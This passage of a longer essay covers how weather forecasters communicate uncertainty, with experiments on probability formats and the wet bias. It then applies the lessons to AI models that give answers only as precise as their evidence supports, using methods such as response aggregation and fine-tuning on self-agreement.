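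An ensemble that varied only the rain and snow would not have exposed this error, because every run would have used the same faulty curve. The range of results would have been too narrow, and people might have trusted it more than a single figure. Asking an assistant the same question repeatedly has the same weakness when the model has learned something false.

A record of past errors is a better safeguard because it includes errors from every source, even sources that forecasters haven't identified. The record had limits in 1997. Ten per cent above the 49-foot forecast is 53.9 feet, slightly below the actual crest, and few past floods had come near that level. But people could have seen from the record that a 52-foot dike left a substantial risk.

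The exact figure also did some good. The February outlook helped the Corps of Engineers obtain $8 million for early flood defences. A vaguer warning, which was true but gave no height, may have helped too. At a press conference in Washington on 18 March, the agency warned of "more water than you've ever seen before", and sales of federal flood insurance then rose sharply. The timing doesn't prove that the warning caused the rise, but the National Research Council considers the rise a sign that people understood.

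### What users wanted afterwards

The survey team asked people in the Red River basin how they would change the forecasts, and their answers differed. Some wanted a single best estimate of the crest. Others wanted a range, though some of them said they would use only its highest value. Some would accept a range only if it was narrow, such as two feet. Others wanted a full probability distribution, giving the chance that the river would exceed each of several heights.

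Forecasters could not honestly have given a two-foot range at record levels. If forecasts were typically off by 5 feet, a useful range had to span about 10 feet. A two-foot range around 49 feet would have missed the actual crest by more than four feet, while looking more careful than a single number. The people who asked for it had just seen the harm a narrow estimate could do, yet they showed the same demand for narrow estimates that Yaniv and Foster found in the laboratory.

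People who would use only the top of a range had a more reasonable request. Someone building a dike needs to know how high the water could plausibly get, and has little use for the middle of the range. But every range leaves out some possibilities, so the highest value means little without a probability. A builder who was given a 10 per cent chance of the water exceeding 54 feet would know what risk remained with a dike of that height.

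Officials in Grand Forks wanted a single number, which the National Research Council concluded was "simply not justified by the state of the science". The council also thought the number effectively shifted responsibility from the city to the weather service. Choosing a dike height from a forecast of 49 feet looked like a matter of adding a margin, whereas a probability distribution would have required officials to decide openly how much risk to accept and what to give up. Some of the demand for exact answers may come from a wish to avoid such decisions.

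Because responses varied so much, the assessment recommended only one immediate change to the forecasts, reporting the river's flow as well as its height. It also asked the regional forecast centre to look into estimating the probability that the river would exceed each outlook figure. The agency later introduced river forecasts that estimated these probabilities from 40 years of rain and snow records. Those records capture uncertainty about the weather but not errors in a rating curve, and participants in the National Research Council's workshop still wanted more use of data on the agency's past accuracy.

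### Competition to name a number first

Forecasters also face pressure from one another. On Wednesday 28 February 2001, a television forecaster in Philadelphia said that 16 to 20 inches of snow were possible, starting the following Monday. According to the National Research Council, other broadcasters then faced growing competitive pressure to make definite forecasts, although most experts agreed that it was too early. By Thursday, many private forecasters and news outlets were giving snow totals. The storm brought 40 inches to part of New Hampshire but largely spared the big cities between New York and Washington. The advisers in Radzevick and Moore's study behaved similarly when they had to compete for customers.

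Competition was probably not the only cause. A storm in January 2000 had surprised forecasters, and they may have been anxious not to miss another.

Anyone can now post a model's map online. The National Weather Service gives an example from the midday run of 20 January 2023 by the GFS, the main American global model. The agency compared the run's snowfall with the Grand Ensemble, which combines 30 American, 50 European and 20 Canadian runs. The GFS amounts were at the 95th percentile, meaning that about 95 per cent of the runs had less snow. The agency judged the GFS run "likely way overdone" and described a map at that level as basically a worst case. Such a forecast can still come true, but if the ensemble is well calibrated, snowfall would exceed that level only about one time in 20.

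Extreme forecast maps are easy to find because there are so many maps to choose from. The National Weather Service alone uses over 30 model systems with more than 150 solutions. If someone looks at 20 independent runs, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one is above the 95th percentile. The true chance is lower because real runs resemble one another. Even so, a person who posts only the snowiest map will exaggerate the forecast, even if every model is sound. A developer who always shows the highest-scoring of many answers creates a similar problem if exact dates raise the score.

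WDEF reports that a GFS run from 18 November 2025 showed a snowstorm over the Tennessee Valley on 30 November, 288 hours ahead. Weather pages shared the map and received thousands of interactions. The next run, six hours later, showed no snow there. Comparing the two runs as a small ensemble would have revealed how little the first map meant, but by then it had spread.

The National Weather Service says that social media accounts and news outlets often publish a single model's map before the agency issues its official snowfall forecast. It worries that people will stay attached to the first forecast they see, a tendency called anchoring. Michael Posey, the emergency manager in DeKalb County, Alabama, fears that residents will ignore real warnings after too many predicted storms fail to arrive. His fear is plausible, but WDEF's report gives no evidence that residents have done this.

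Platforms may reward this behaviour. In NPR's *Weather influencers are going viral. How much should we trust them?* (2026), the atmospheric scientist Gary Lackmann says people can "cherry-pick" one model to sensationalise a forecast. Matthew Cappucci, a meteorologist with a large online following, says the most outlandish information always attracts more followers. But explaining the weather well can evidently attract a large audience too. Ryan Hall's YouTube channel has over three million subscribers, and experts told NPR that he offers generally solid information.

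### Snow totals in phone apps

Phone apps brought the same problem to people who weren't following weather accounts. A winter storm from 23 to 26 January 2026 stretched over 2,300 miles of the United States and had more than 240 million people in its path, according to ForecastWatch's *Major U.S. Snowstorm Forecast Accuracy Analysis January 23-26* (2026). Before it arrived, Apple's weather app projected ten inches or more of snow across Northern Virginia, and the figures spread through group chats. Klavon (2026) reports in *NBC4 Weather Forecaster Calls Out Apple's Weather App* that Doug Kammerer, NBC4's chief meteorologist, told people to get their forecasts from human experts instead.

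The app's totals could also change sharply, from 18 inches one day to 8 the next, and meteorologists say most weather apps have this problem (Cult of Mac, 2026). In *The coming winter storm*, Borenstein and Webber (2026) explain that many apps use raw model data with no human oversight, and that this data can be unreliable in extreme events.

Broadcasters have an interest in the argument because they compete with these apps. Human oversight would not be enough, since a human forecaster predicted 16 to 20 inches for Philadelphia in 2001. The fault lies in presenting each figure without its uncertainty; a forecast can reasonably change when new observations come in. An app that showed "5 to 20 inches" on the first day and "4 to 14 inches" on the second would have passed on the new information without seeming to contradict itself.

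### From a single run to an ensemble

Weather centres have had the means to show this uncertainty for more than 30 years. The Met Office was studying repeated runs by 1986, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing ensemble forecasts for the days ahead in 1992. Mylne, Walters and colleagues explain in *Ensemble Classes of Use Cases* that, for most of the time since, ensembles mainly supplemented a single run with a finer grid.

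Limited computing power helps explain the delay. Halving the distance between grid points quadruples their number and usually requires time steps half as long, so each run takes about eight times as much computation. A forecasting centre could use its computers for one detailed run or many coarser ones. The detailed run looked more impressive, but the extra detail was of little use once errors had grown larger than the grid squares.

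ECMWF removed that trade-off in June 2023, when it refined its ensemble's grid from 18 to 9 km, matching its separate high-resolution forecast. ECMWF's *Plans for high-resolution forecast (HRES) and ensemble forecast (ENS) control run* described two further upgrades. The first, planned for October 2024, would make the high-resolution forecast identical to the control, the one ensemble run that starts from the unaltered analysis. The second, planned for October 2025, would merge the two forecasts. The second upgrade went live on 12 May 2026, when ECMWF (2026) announced that it had removed the duplication.

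The single run continues as the "ENS control", and the plan is still to release it before the rest of the ensemble. People who want to be the first to post a map can therefore still post one run before the spread is available. ECMWF's newer AI forecasting system also has Single and Ensemble versions.

The Met Office has gone less far in practice. From 2022 to 2024 it developed a new forecasting process and training materials for all staff, and according to Mylne, ensembles would replace its separate single runs in 2026. In *Using our models to forecast weather*, the Met Office calls itself the first national weather service to move to fully ensemble-based global and regional forecasting. It argues that single runs are becoming harder to make more accurate, and that the range of outcomes gives a better estimate of the most likely one.

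The switch to ensemble forecasting does not appear to be complete. The systems the Met Office introduced in January 2026 still include single-run models for the globe and the UK, both with finer grids than the matching ensembles. The Met Office's *Climate News* (2026), sent out on 14 October, called ensemble forecasting "a cornerstone of modern weather prediction" but did not announce an end to single runs.

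The Met Office already feeds blended ensemble data into its website and app, but says that using ensembles "will not always change the look of our forecasts". Its article *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts* reports research suggesting that people can understand probabilities better than forecasters had assumed, yet the agency says it will continue to give the public a deterministic forecast.

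## What happens when weather users are given ranges and probabilities

Forecasters withheld probabilities for years, partly because they expected people to misunderstand them. Since the early 2000s, researchers have tested that expectation by giving people different versions of the same forecast and paying them based on their decisions.

### Salting roads for money

Roulston, Bolton and colleagues (2006), in *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information*, had 51 students at Pennsylvania State University play the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 30 nights, players saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost 1,000 tokens. Players who left the roads unsalted on a freezing night paid a penalty, from 2,000 tokens on a Saturday to 10,000 on a Wednesday. To earn the most on average, a player should salt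 whenever

p × L > C

where p is the chance of freezing, L the penalty and C the cost of salting. On a Wednesday, that means salting at any chance above 10 per cent, and on a Saturday only above 50 per cent.

The player can't work out p, the chance of freezing, from a single forecast temperature. Suppose the forecast is 34°F, two degrees above freezing, with a standard error of 1 degree, so the actual temperature is within 1 degree of the forecast about two thirds of the time. The chance of freezing is about 2 per cent, and leaving the roads unsalted on a Wednesday costs about 230 tokens on average. With a standard error of 4 degrees, the chance is about 31 per cent and the average cost about 3,100 tokens. The player should salt only in the second case, although the forecast is 34°F in both.

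One group saw only the temperature and knew that forecasts were typically off by about 2 degrees. Another also saw each night's standard error, and the last group saw the standard error and the chance of freezing. Everyone played three games, and these were the average results per game.

| Information | Expected profit (tokens) | Variance of profit (millions) | Actual profit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
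| Temperature only | 14,180 | 46.4 | 14,530 |
| With standard error | 15,590 | 32.0 | 14,530 |
| With standard error and chance of freezing | 15,840 | 33.8 | 14,690 |

Expected profit is the average profit a player's decisions would earn across all the temperatures that could have followed, and variance measures the risk the player took. Adding the standard error raised expected profit by about 10 per cent and cut the variance by almost a third. Also showing the chance of freezing made no significant further difference, though no group saw it without the standard error.

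Actual profits were nearly the same in all three groups because luck outweighed the difference over 90 nights. Players who judged the forecasts by their own winnings would have had no reason to prefer the fuller ones. If the same is true outside the laboratory, users' satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a range or probability helped them.

The extra information mattered only on nights when the decision was close. A simple rule that ignored each night's uncertainty, salting whenever the forecast was within 2 degrees of freezing, would have differed from the best strategy on just 6 nights in the first game, 2 in the second and 3 in the third. Roulston and Todd Kaplan later tested ranges at the University of Exeter, in *A laboratory-based study of understanding of uncertainty in 5-day site-specific temperature forecasts*. Students who saw ranges correctly picked the likelier of two temperature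 events 85.2 per cent of the time, compared with 68.5 per cent for those who saw single temperatures. Most of the gap again came from questions where the range added useful information.

### Trust when forecasts go wrong

Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc measured trust, which Roulston and colleagues had not done, in a version of the road game published in 2012. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes the first experiment, with 304 students at the University of Washington. Salting cost $1,000 of play money and the penalty was always $6,000, so players should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was 17 per cent or more. They played for 120 nights, and the forecasts were off by an average of 3.3°F on half of them and 6.5°F on the other half.

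All players saw a forecast temperature. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and a third saw it as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). The fourth group got a computer's recommendation on whether to salt. The table covers players who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Losses are nightly averages compared with the best strategy. Players rated their trust from 1 to 5.

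| Added to the temperature | Loss, smaller errors | Loss, larger errors | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.58 |
| Frequency | $89 | $320 | 2.82 |
| Recommendation | $127 | $459 | 2.21 |
| Nothing | $140 | $521 | 2.14 |

Players who saw probabilities made better decisions than those who saw only a temperature, and they trusted the forecasts more. When forecast errors grew, trust fell in every group, and LeClerc found no significant evidence that it fell less among players who saw probabilities.

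Probabilities did limit the harm that larger forecast errors did to decisions. LeClerc compared nights on which salting was the right choice at both levels of error. Players without probabilities salted on 63 per cent of these nights when errors were small and 58 per cent when errors were large. For players with probabilities, the share rose from 64 to 72 per cent. People have a reason to ignore a bare temperature that keeps turning out wrong, but a higher stated chance of freezing encourages them to act.

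All these benefits disappeared for players who saw the less accurate forecasts first. Their decisions were about equally good with or without probabilities, even after the forecasts improved. They also rated their trust in the more accurate forecasts at 2.36, compared with 2.86 among players who had seen those forecasts first. Early bad forecasts apparently led people to discount the probabilities too, although the probabilities were reliable throughout.

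The recommendations came from a program that applied the 17 per cent rule exactly, so anyone who always followed them would have made the best decision every night. Players often didn't follow them, and did no better than those who saw only a temperature. In later experiments, Joslyn and LeClerc got the best results by giving both a recommendation and the probability. People may be more willing to follow advice when they can see the reason for it.

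Even players who saw probabilities were far from perfect. Those who said they salted above a certain percentage gave an average threshold of 31 per cent, nearly twice the correct one. Only 2 of the 155 players who saw probabilities and described their strategy mentioned weighing the cost of salting against the penalty. Players could use a probability to tell a riskier night from a safer one without working out exactly when to act.

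### What people say they want

People also say they are open to this kind of forecast. Rebecca Morss, Julie Demuth and Jeffrey Lazo published a survey of the American public in 2008. *Communicating Probability Forecasts* (Mylne, 2023) reports that about 70 per cent of respondents preferred a forecast with uncertainty information or were willing to receive one, and only 7 per cent preferred a single figure. The 70 per cent overstates the demand because it includes people who were merely willing to receive such a forecast. Most respondents also preferred a percentage or plain words to "1 in 10" or betting odds.

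People who see a single forecast without its uncertainty assume their own margin of error, which may be inaccurate. Among LeClerc's players who saw only a temperature, the most common rule was to salt at 34°F, which makes sense only if the forecast could be wrong. In the Weather Game, an online experiment with over 8,000 players, people who saw only a rain symbol overestimated the chance of rain on average.

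The Met Office says that public understanding "should not be a barrier" to probability forecasts. It bases this view on a review of 25 years of research, written by one of its scientists, Ken Mylne, and announced on 3 February 2026. The agency has an interest in that conclusion because it is moving to ensembles and ran or commissioned several of the studies. *Probability forecasts* (2026), the first part of the review, acknowledges that ensembles are harder to interpret and communicate than single forecasts.

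The conclusion has independent support. Roulston and colleagues ran their road game with university funding, and LeClerc's work came from another American university. The broadest support comes from Joseph Ripberger and colleagues, who reviewed 327 studies in 2022. By Mylne's account, nearly all the studies that compared probabilities with definite statements found that probabilities improved decisions, trust or understanding. Ripberger and colleagues concluded that average people can use probabilities if forecasters present them carefully. Presentation matters because people have badly misread some common formats.

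### Ranges and percentages that people misread

In 2005 Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues published a survey of what people in five cities thought "a 30 per cent chance of rain tomorrow" meant. Meteorologists mean that it rains on 3 out of 10 days with a forecast like this. New York was the only city where most people chose that meaning. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30 per cent of the time, followed by rain over 30 per cent of the area. Someone who chose the most common answer would expect about seven hours of rain, when the forecast gives a 70 per cent chance of a dry day.

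The survey may exaggerate the problem. Marie Juanchich and Miroslav Sirota argued in 2019 that such studies worded the correct answer clumsily. When they offered "30 per cent of simulations predict rain" as an answer, the vast majority chose it. Morss and colleagues also pointed out that people can use a forecast well without being able to define it. But in *What a rain cloud really means on weather apps* (Rhodes, 2026), Rob Thompson, a meteorologist at the University of Reading, says some people still think the figure is the share of the area that will get rain, and others think 30 per cent means light drizzle.

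Ranges can cause a similar mistake. In a study published in 2013, Sonia Savelli and Susan Joslyn showed people a forecast of the day's high temperature, with a bracket marking its probable range. Many people took the top of the bracket for the daytime high and the bottom for the night-time low, although a key beside the graphic explained what the bracket meant. They were reading one uncertain forecast as two definite ones. If the bracket ran from 60 to 70°F, for example, they would expect a night-time low of 60, even though the forecast didn't cover the night. People made this mistake far less often when the same range appeared as text.

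The best-known example is the "cone of uncertainty" on American hurricane maps. The cone starts at the storm's current position and widens along its expected path. Forecasters have traditionally drawn it so that the centre of the storm stays inside about two thirds of the time. Kenneth Broad and colleagues described in 2007 how Floridians had misread it during the 2004 hurricane season. Some thought they were safe outside the cone, though wind and flooding can reach well beyond it. Others looked only at the line down the middle, which shows a single predicted path. In later experiments, people who saw the cone tended to think the storm itself was growing.

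In each case, people mistook a measure of uncertainty for a fact about the weather, such as hours of rain, the temperature at night or the size of a storm. An assistant that answers "1740 to 1750" could cause the same mistake, because a reader might read the two years as the engraver's birth and death. Answering "born in some year between 1740 and 1750" would prevent it.

### What made a format easier to use

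Adding a number to a picture or phrase is one of the better-supported ways to improve a forecast. Players of the Weather Game ran an ice cream stall and used forecasts to decide where and when to sell. They answered better when the forecast gave a figure such as 40 per cent than when it gave the same information as a symbol or a rating of high, medium or low. Adding a bar to the number neither helped nor hurt. Ripberger and colleagues recommend putting a number directly beside any verbal expression of likelihood, as in "severe thunderstorms are possible (20% chance) this evening". Without one, readers assume very different probabilities, as the studies of the word "possible" showed.

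In a 2009 study, Joslyn and colleagues found that fewer people misread a chance of rain when the forecast also gave the chance of no rain. A forecast of "30 per cent chance of rain, 70 per cent chance of no rain" is hard to misread as rain for 30 per cent of the day.

The choice between percentages and frequencies seems to matter less. LeClerc's players did about equally well with either, and Ripberger and colleagues found roughly balanced evidence. In another Exeter experiment, by Marimo and colleagues in 2015, students who saw temperature ranges as a graph decided faster than those who saw a table. They were also slightly less accurate, but that difference could have been due to chance. When a single temperature was enough to answer the question, students who saw only that temperature did marginally better than those given ranges.

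People did not always prefer the forecasts that helped them most. In 2014 a research company called Navigator showed mock-ups of Met Office forecasts to four focus groups and 60 other people. Participants found graphs of many possible temperatures complicated and confusing. The Weather Game instead tested the decisions people made with forecasts, and players who saw the most complex temperature forecast made correct decisions most often. These players had chosen to take part, though, so they may have been more patient with complicated forecasts than most people.

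Navigator's participants liked a simple display with two weather symbols for each period, one under "most likely" and the other under "chance of". They found "chance" and "risk" clearer than "confidence" and "uncertainty", and some thought a figure like 73 per cent was too precise. However, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) concluded from millions of forecasts that one company, CustomWeather, could forecast the chance of rain to the nearest 1 per cent.

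### One rain cloud for a whole day

A forecaster can have good probabilities and still lose them when presenting the forecast. In 2026 more than 80 British visitor attractions, led by Chester Zoo and the marketing agency Navigate, complained to the Met Office about apps that sum up 24 hours in one symbol. Chester Zoo objected that a brief shower at 6 am could put a rain cloud on the whole day and keep families at home. It said it was not challenging the accuracy of forecasts.

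The evidence for the attractions' losses is weak. Navigate says visits drop by an average of around 30 per cent when an unfavourable icon appears, but the zoo's announcement also describes this as a drop of "up to" 30 per cent. Navigate works for more than 50 attractions and helped organise the campaign. Its statement includes no data to separate the effect of the icon from that of bad weather, which also keeps people at home. The other headline figure, a loss of up to £137,000 in a day, is given without a source or calculation.

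The Museums Association's *Met Office responds to visitor attraction concerns about weather app* explains how the Met Office's app chooses its daily symbol. Each hour from 6 am to 6 pm counts twice and the remaining hours count once, which makes 36 slots. If 13 or more slots have at least a 50 per cent chance of rain, the app shows rain. Hours drop out of the count as they pass.

At the start of the day, this rule gives little support to the zoo's complaint. A shower at 6 am fills only two slots, and rain in all 12 night-time hours fills 12, but a rain symbol needs 13. The zoo particularly criticised other companies' apps, which may use cruder rules. According to Rhodes, BBC Weather, for example, sometimes shows a rain cloud for the day when the chance of rain is 50 per cent or less.

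The Met Office's rule can also make a day look too dry. Certain rain from noon until 6 pm fills 12 slots, so a family could see no rain symbol and then have rain all afternoon. A day with a 40 per cent chance of rain in every hour fills no slots, although it will very probably rain at some point. Any rule that produces a single symbol will make some such errors, because it has to give the same symbol to days with very different risks.

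The Met Office replied that it is hard for any weather app to reduce complicated weather to simple symbols, and it urged people to check the hourly forecast. The hourly forecast contains the missing information, but the attractions' complaint is about people who only glance at the top line. The Met Office has met the campaigners and says it will weigh their points against the needs of other sectors.

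Their proposals included separate symbols for day and night, short written summaries such as "showers early, brighter later", and a bar showing the percentage of hours expected to be dry. The first two would restore useful detail without requiring anyone to interpret a probability. But many people already misread "30 per cent chance of rain" as rain for 30 per cent of the time, and a bar that does show a percentage of the time could reinforce that mistake.

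### The wet bias

Forecast probabilities can be inaccurate as well as misread. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared about 169,000 forecasts for 42 American locations with the rain that followed. The Weather Channel, a television network and website, forecast a 20 per cent chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and it rained only 5.5 per cent of those times. Its same-day forecasts between 40 and 90 per cent were well calibrated. The tendency to overstate the chance of rain has become known as the wet bias.

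Suppose a road manager with LeClerc's costs relied on ice forecasts with the same bias. If the forecast gives a 20 per cent chance of ice, the manager should salt the roads. But if the true chance is 5.5 per cent, the manager is spending $1,000 to avoid an average loss of $330. People who dislike getting wet can already choose to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is low. If the forecaster also raises the probability, their dislike of getting wet is counted twice.

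The usual explanation is that audiences resent unexpected rain much more than an unexpected dry day. Nate Silver popularised it in his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*. Bruce Rose of The Weather Channel told Silver that a forecast with no bias towards rain would probably get the company into trouble.

Rose had also helped Bickel and Kim, who offer a more technical explanation. The Weather Channel's forecasters changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program, not the forecasters, then adjusted the probability to match. The program counted every chance of rain up to 29 per cent as dry and seems to have treated these chances as nearly equivalent, so low probabilities could easily end up too high. Both explanations may be true, since a company that hears complaints mainly about unexpected rain has little reason to fix a program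 that overstates the chance of it. But Bickel and Kim's data show only that the bias existed, so the evidence that audiences caused it is largely Rose's remark.

The longest-range forecasts had a different fault, which audience pressure explains less well because human forecasters rarely adjusted these forecasts. Eight days ahead, The Weather Channel's computers forecast a 60 per cent chance of rain 4,082 times and a 50 per cent chance only 95 times. Nine days ahead, the forecasts ranged from 0 to 60 per cent, but the actual frequency of rain stayed between 12 and 32 per cent whatever the forecast. These probabilities were also falsely precise, since giving the average frequency of rain every day would have been more accurate.

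The wet bias had shrunk a few years later. Bickel and colleagues examined forecasts from 2008 to 2010 and found that The Weather Channel's average chance of rain was slightly too low overall. Its next-day forecasts for the colder half of the year were still too wet. They gave an average chance of 24.8 per cent, but it rained 21.6 per cent of the time. Bickel and colleagues did not check same-day forecasts, where the 20 per cent figure had been misleading.

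It is less clear whether today's apps have a wet bias. Meteorologists at the University of Reading have been comparing BBC Weather and the Met Office's app with the weather at their own observatory. Rhodes reports that, on average, the apps rated rain more likely than not 17 per cent of the time, and that it actually rained 12 per cent of the time. This may look like a wet bias, but an unbiased forecaster could produce the same figures. If the forecaster gave a 55 per cent chance of rain on 17 per cent of occasions, rain after those forecasts should account for only about 9 per cent of all occasions, and rain after lower forecasts could easily bring the total to 12. To settle the question, the Reading team would have to group the forecasts by stated probability, as Bickel and Kim did, and check how often it rained in each group.

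## Answering only as precisely as the evidence allows

A forecaster who can't tell which town will get the snow can still name the county. Likewise, an assistant can answer "the 1740s" when its evidence doesn't support "14 March 1743". Such an answer is often more useful than a hedge or "I don't know". Choosing how precise to be is hard, because an answer can be too vague as well as too specific.

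### Keeping what several answers share

In 2024, Yona and colleagues proposed a method for this called decoding with response aggregation (DRAG). The model answers the same question several times. A further prompt then combines these answers into the most specific statement consistent with all of them, or "I don't know" if they have nothing meaningful in common. The three birthdays ChatGPT gave for Mark Bils would become "1958". If the answers to a question about a birthplace were Hamburg, Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin, a majority vote would return Hamburg, but DRAG should return Germany.

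Ordinary tests would mark "Germany" wrong, so the researchers built one that accepts answers at several levels of detail. It has 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 right answers each. For Fiona Lewis's birthplace, for example, it accepts Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex or England. A separate measure gives more credit for more specific answers.

When Google's PaLM 2 answered normally, accepting coarser answers raised its measured accuracy by only about 5 points, because it rarely gave them. The gain was nearly 20 points with DRAG, which changes how the model answers.

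DRAG also left fewer questions unanswered than prompts that allowed "I don't know", for a similar reduction in errors. The medium-sized PaLM 2 was wrong on half the questions when it answered normally, and both methods cut this to between 35 and 37 per cent. The model declined up to 20 per cent of questions with the "I don't know" prompts but only 7 per cent with DRAG, which gave a correct but coarse answer to another 20 per cent.

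The benefit was largest for obscure subjects. Accuracy on exact answers fell steeply as subjects became less well known, while accuracy on answers at any level of precision eventually stopped falling. Models may therefore retain rough facts about people like the engraver even when they have no reliable details. But Yona and colleagues acknowledge that some of the less precise answers could be guesses. A model might answer "Russia" because a name sounds Russian.

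### What a decade is worth

A score that treats all true answers alike will favour the vaguest. Ellinger and Groh instead give credit for how far an answer narrows down a period of 1,000 years. If w is the width of the answer in years, a right answer earns

log(1,000 / w) / log(1,000 × 365)

The divisor gives a correct exact day a score of 1. Each tenfold narrowing adds 0.18, so a correct century scores 0.18 and a correct decade 0.36. A wrong answer scores −1 at any level of precision, and no answer scores 0. With the chances assumed earlier, the engraver's birth date gives these results.

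| Answer | Credit if right | Chance of being right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eighteenth century | 0.18 | 98 per cent | 0.16 |
| The 1740s | 0.36 | 90 per cent | 0.22 |
| 1743 | 0.54 | 55 per cent | −0.15 |
| 14 March 1743 | 1.00 | 10 per cent | −0.80 |

Giving the decade, for example, scores 0.90 × 0.36 − 0.10. The decade is the best answer, and "I don't know" is better than the year or the day.

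This ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. At −2, the century would narrowly beat the decade, and at −9 the assistant should say nothing. The standard penalty is fairly lenient towards exact answers. An exact day would beat the decade once its chance of being right passed 61 per cent. A date that is wrong nearly four times in ten can therefore score higher than a decade that is wrong one time in ten, which a museum writing a label might not accept.

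The score also assumes that the user can't narrow the engraver's dates to less than a thousand years, but anyone who has seen the prints can probably guess the century. If the starting period is 100 years, "the eighteenth century" scores zero even when right, and the expected score for naming the decade falls to about 0.10. For a user who already knows the decade, the most useful reply is that the evidence doesn't support a more precise date.

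A coarser answer leaves out information, and this score doesn't measure that loss. A reader told only "the 1740s" doesn't learn that 1743 is more likely than not, which a list of alternatives with probabilities could have included.

### Training a model to stop at the right level

DRAG needs many answers to produce one. Ellinger and Groh tried to teach models to give the right level of detail in a single answer. They used 1,640 people from a Wikipedia list of important biographies and kept a tenth of them for testing. For the rest, they built training examples as follows:

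1. Ask the model 20 times when or where a person was born or died.
2. Find the most specific value that at least 16 of the 20 answers support. Answers that give different days in 1879 still support "1879".
3. Rewrite the model's own answers so that they state only this value. If no value reaches 16, use "I don't know".
4. Fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers.

The value does not have to be true. The researchers wanted each model to report what it already repeated reliably, because earlier work suggests that teaching a model new facts through fine-tuning can make it fabricate more. The training examples therefore differed between models. LFM2.5, the smallest, consistently gave the same exact day for only 89 training questions, while Gemma 4, the largest, did so for 1,318. A few extra examples covered other kinds of question, such as who founded a company.

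The table shows the results for dates. The last column shows the results of a much simpler alternative with no training. It cuts all of the original model's dates to one level of precision, the century for LFM2.5 and the year for the others, chosen afterwards to give the best score.

| Model | Right before | Right after | Score before | Score after | Score with dates cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
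| LFM2.5 (1.2 billion parameters) | 14 per cent | 56 per cent | −0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 (3 billion) | 38 per cent | 70 per cent | −0.24 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.5 (9 billion) | 61 per cent | 70 per cent | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 50 per cent | 63 per cent | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

Keeping only the year in Ministral's dates raised its accuracy from 38 to 75 per cent. More than a third of its original answers had the right year but a day or month that was wrong or that the researchers could not verify.

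Training improved the score for dates in all four models, and a control experiment suggests that the agreement step was responsible. When the researchers trained LFM2.5 on single answers rewritten in the same way but without the agreement step, its score fell slightly. Training beat simply cutting the dates by a margin clearly larger than chance only in Ministral, and it did significantly worse than cutting them in Gemma.

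The three smaller models' scores also rose on places. Ministral gave fewer right answers after training, 32 per cent compared with 44, but it made far fewer errors. With no penalty for errors, training lowered the place scores of all four models. The benefit of training on places therefore depends on choosing to treat a wrong answer as worse than none, which is reasonable for most factual questions.

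### Where training made a model worse

The researchers also tested the models on kinds of questions left out of training, such as who wrote a book or who someone married. They counted an answer as correct at any suitable level of detail.

| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after | No answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 | 7 and 38 per cent | 93 and 48 per cent | 0 and 13 per cent |
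| Ministral 3 | 12 and 36 per cent | 88 and 58 per cent | 0 and 5 per cent |
| Qwen3.5 | 20 and 53 per cent | 79 and 44 per cent | 1 and 3 per cent |
| Gemma 4 | 25 and 36 per cent | 24 and 61 per cent | 51 and 3 per cent |

Before training, the three smaller models guessed at nearly every question, and training roughly halved the errors of two of them. Gemma declined half the questions before training and almost none afterward, and its errors more than doubled.

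Ellinger and Groh then compared each model's old and new answers directly. They ranked a right answer above no answer, no answer above a wrong one, and the more detailed of two right answers above the other. Gemma's old answers won 47 to 49 per cent of the comparisons, depending on how the researchers measured detail, and its new ones won 14 per cent. By one of those measures, the old answers won 1,103 times, and in 916 of those cases Gemma had replaced "I don't know" with a wrong answer.

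The researchers suspect that requiring 16 of 20 answers to agree was too lenient, though they did not retrain the models to check. Their other figures support this. Only 105 of Gemma's 4,339 training questions about people had "I don't know" as the target, compared with 748 of 3,418 for LFM2.5. If they had required all 20 of Gemma's answers to agree, the average score of its training targets for dates would have risen from 0.26 to 0.36, and 86 per cent of the questions would still have had a target. A model that repeats its answers more often, including the wrong ones, probably needs a stricter rule.

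Gemma also scored higher on places when prompted to give a broader answer if it was unsure of the details (0.33) than it did after training (0.17). The same prompt had no effect on LFM2.5. Fine-tuning on agreement may be the wrong method for a model that can already follow such an instruction.

### Long answers, one claim at a time

Most replies contain many claims, and only a few of them may be too specific. In February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard stated in a demonstration that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Other telescopes had done so nearly two decades earlier. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value after the error. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) points out that the statement would have been true without the words "very first".

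Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a system that makes such edits after a model has written its answer, described in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*. It splits the answer into separate claims, writes a less precise version of each, and scores how well the evidence supports both versions. It keeps the original claim if the support is strong enough, uses the less precise version if only that is well supported, and otherwise leaves the claim out. The researchers set the cut-offs on separate examples so that unsupported claims would very probably make up less than 10 per cent of those that remained.

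They tested it on 2,280 answers by GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, which contained 11,705 claims. Their score gives 1 point for a supported original claim, 0.6 for a supported coarser one, 0 for an omission and −1 for any unsupported claim. "Specificity kept" uses the same weights of 1, 0.6 and 0, whether or not the claims are supported.

| Treatment | Claims left | Supported | Specificity kept | Score per claim |
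|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the answer alone | 11,705 | 92.3 per cent | 100 per cent | 0.846 |
| Keep or withhold whole answers | 7,365 | 98.3 per cent | 62.9 per cent | 0.607 |
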